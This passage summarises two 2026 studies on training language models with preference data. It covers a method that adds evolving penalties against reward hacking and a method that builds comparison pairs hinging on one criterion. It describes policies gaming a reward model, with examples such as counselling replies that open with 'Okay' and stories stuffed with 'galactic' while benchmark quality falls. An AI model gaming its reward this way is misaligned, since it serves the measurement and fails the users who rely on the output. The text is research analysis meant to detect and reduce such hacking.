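A rubric can only protect what its writers thought to include. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep a reward model trained on overall preferences and add penalties for faults that appear as training proceeds. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, marked to show which ones the reward model is encouraging. It looks for undesirable habits among those and can describe one new habit as a penalty. An AI judge then checks every answer for the habits on the current list, and the policy earns

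$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. The researchers call the method Dynalize.

They tested it on short stories and on counselling replies, the latter with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. For two outside benchmarks, the table gives the average score over the last quarter of training and the best score each run reached.

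| Task and benchmark | Reward model only, at the end | With penalties, at the end | Best score without penalties | Best score with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.39 | 3.84 | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Short stories (EQ-Bench) | 56.0 | 60.8 | 58.9 | 62.1 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the benchmark scores declined. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay" and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic". With penalties, the reward model's scores were lower but the benchmark scores were higher.

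All five components of the counselling benchmark ended higher with the penalties, so the damage didn't move to another part of it. The quality of communication specific to AI systems gained most (2.52 to 3.66), and clinical accuracy gained least (3.54 to 3.73). Some penalised habits persisted at low rates, and the list grew as the language model found new ones. Retraining the reward model on the habits already found didn't prevent hacking either, which suggests that a policy can find others.

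Most of the habits described involve giving too much weight to a visible cue. A penalty could in principle target an omission, such as leaving out a needed warning, but two rules make such a penalty unlikely to arise and last when the warning is rarely needed. A fault must appear in answers to at least two prompts before the language model can propose a penalty for it, and a penalty is dropped as soon as a check finds no answer that triggers it. Suppose 1% of prompts call for the warning about cold remedies. Each round of discovery covers 16 prompts, so the chance that a round includes at least two such prompts is about 1%, or roughly one in three over a whole training run. Even if the penalty were proposed and each check covered all 32 prompts in a training batch, 73% of batches would contain no such prompt, and checking any one of those would remove the penalty. A broader penalty for missing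 safety advice would last longer.

### Comparisons built around one criterion

When every answer in the data includes the warning, or every answer omits it, no new weighting can show how much it matters. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from a criterion and look for comparisons whose outcome depends on it. For a criterion such as "cite primary sources", a language model writes questions where the criterion might matter, and several models answer each one, giving 20 answers in all. An AI judge scores how well each answer meets the criterion. The same judge also scores each answer's general quality, using a separate prompt that doesn't mention the criterion.

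Two filters follow. The researchers discard a question unless at least two answers clearly meet the criterion and at least two clearly fail it. They also require the answers that meet it to have higher general quality, by between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. A smaller gap suggests that the criterion doesn't matter for that question, and a larger one that the answers differ in some trivial way. For each remaining pair they calculate an attribution ratio,

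$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

where $\Delta_A$ is the gap between the two answers on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ is the gap in general quality. If the answers differ by 5 points on the criterion and 2 in quality, the ratio is 1. If they differ by 3 and 6, it is 0.5, and the researchers reject the pair because something other than the criterion probably explains most of the difference. They train the policy directly on the pairs that remain.

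For a fair comparison on general tasks, 20,000 new pairs were built using criteria taken from HelpSteer3, a set of 35,000 pairs judged by people. Qwen3-8B did better on every general benchmark reported when trained on the new pairs than when trained on HelpSteer3. It scored 86.3 against 84.5 on IFEval, a strict test of following instructions. On a creative writing test it scored 74.5, while training on HelpSteer3 left it at 59.0, its score before training. Training on pairs built from Chinese statutes raised its score on a legal reasoning test from 55.6 to 61.6, whereas training on HelpSteer3 lowered it to 45.0. On medical questions, training on only 2,000 new pairs gave about the same score as HelpSteer3 (45.3 against 45.2). All these results come from single training runs.

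None of the untrained model's benchmark scores fell after training on the new pairs, so there is no sign in them that the damage moved elsewhere. The benchmarks also don't measure whether the trained model met the particular criteria more often, which would directly test whether the method restores a neglected attribute.

The filters could reintroduce neglect of minor attributes. If the judge scoring general quality doesn't notice that a warning is missing, answers with the warning will score no higher than those without it, and the researchers will discard the question as irrelevant to the criterion. The method also depends on the models producing both kinds of answer. If the models include a warning only 2% of the time, about 94% of questions will have fewer than two answers with it and drop out.

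For the medical data, the researchers started with 22,000 criteria and had 2,000 pairs after filtering, mainly because many of the criteria, like the warning about cold remedies, matter only in very specific situations. Editing answers to add or remove the warning, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with other attributes, would guarantee pairs that differ in it, and a pharmacist could decide which questions need the warning.
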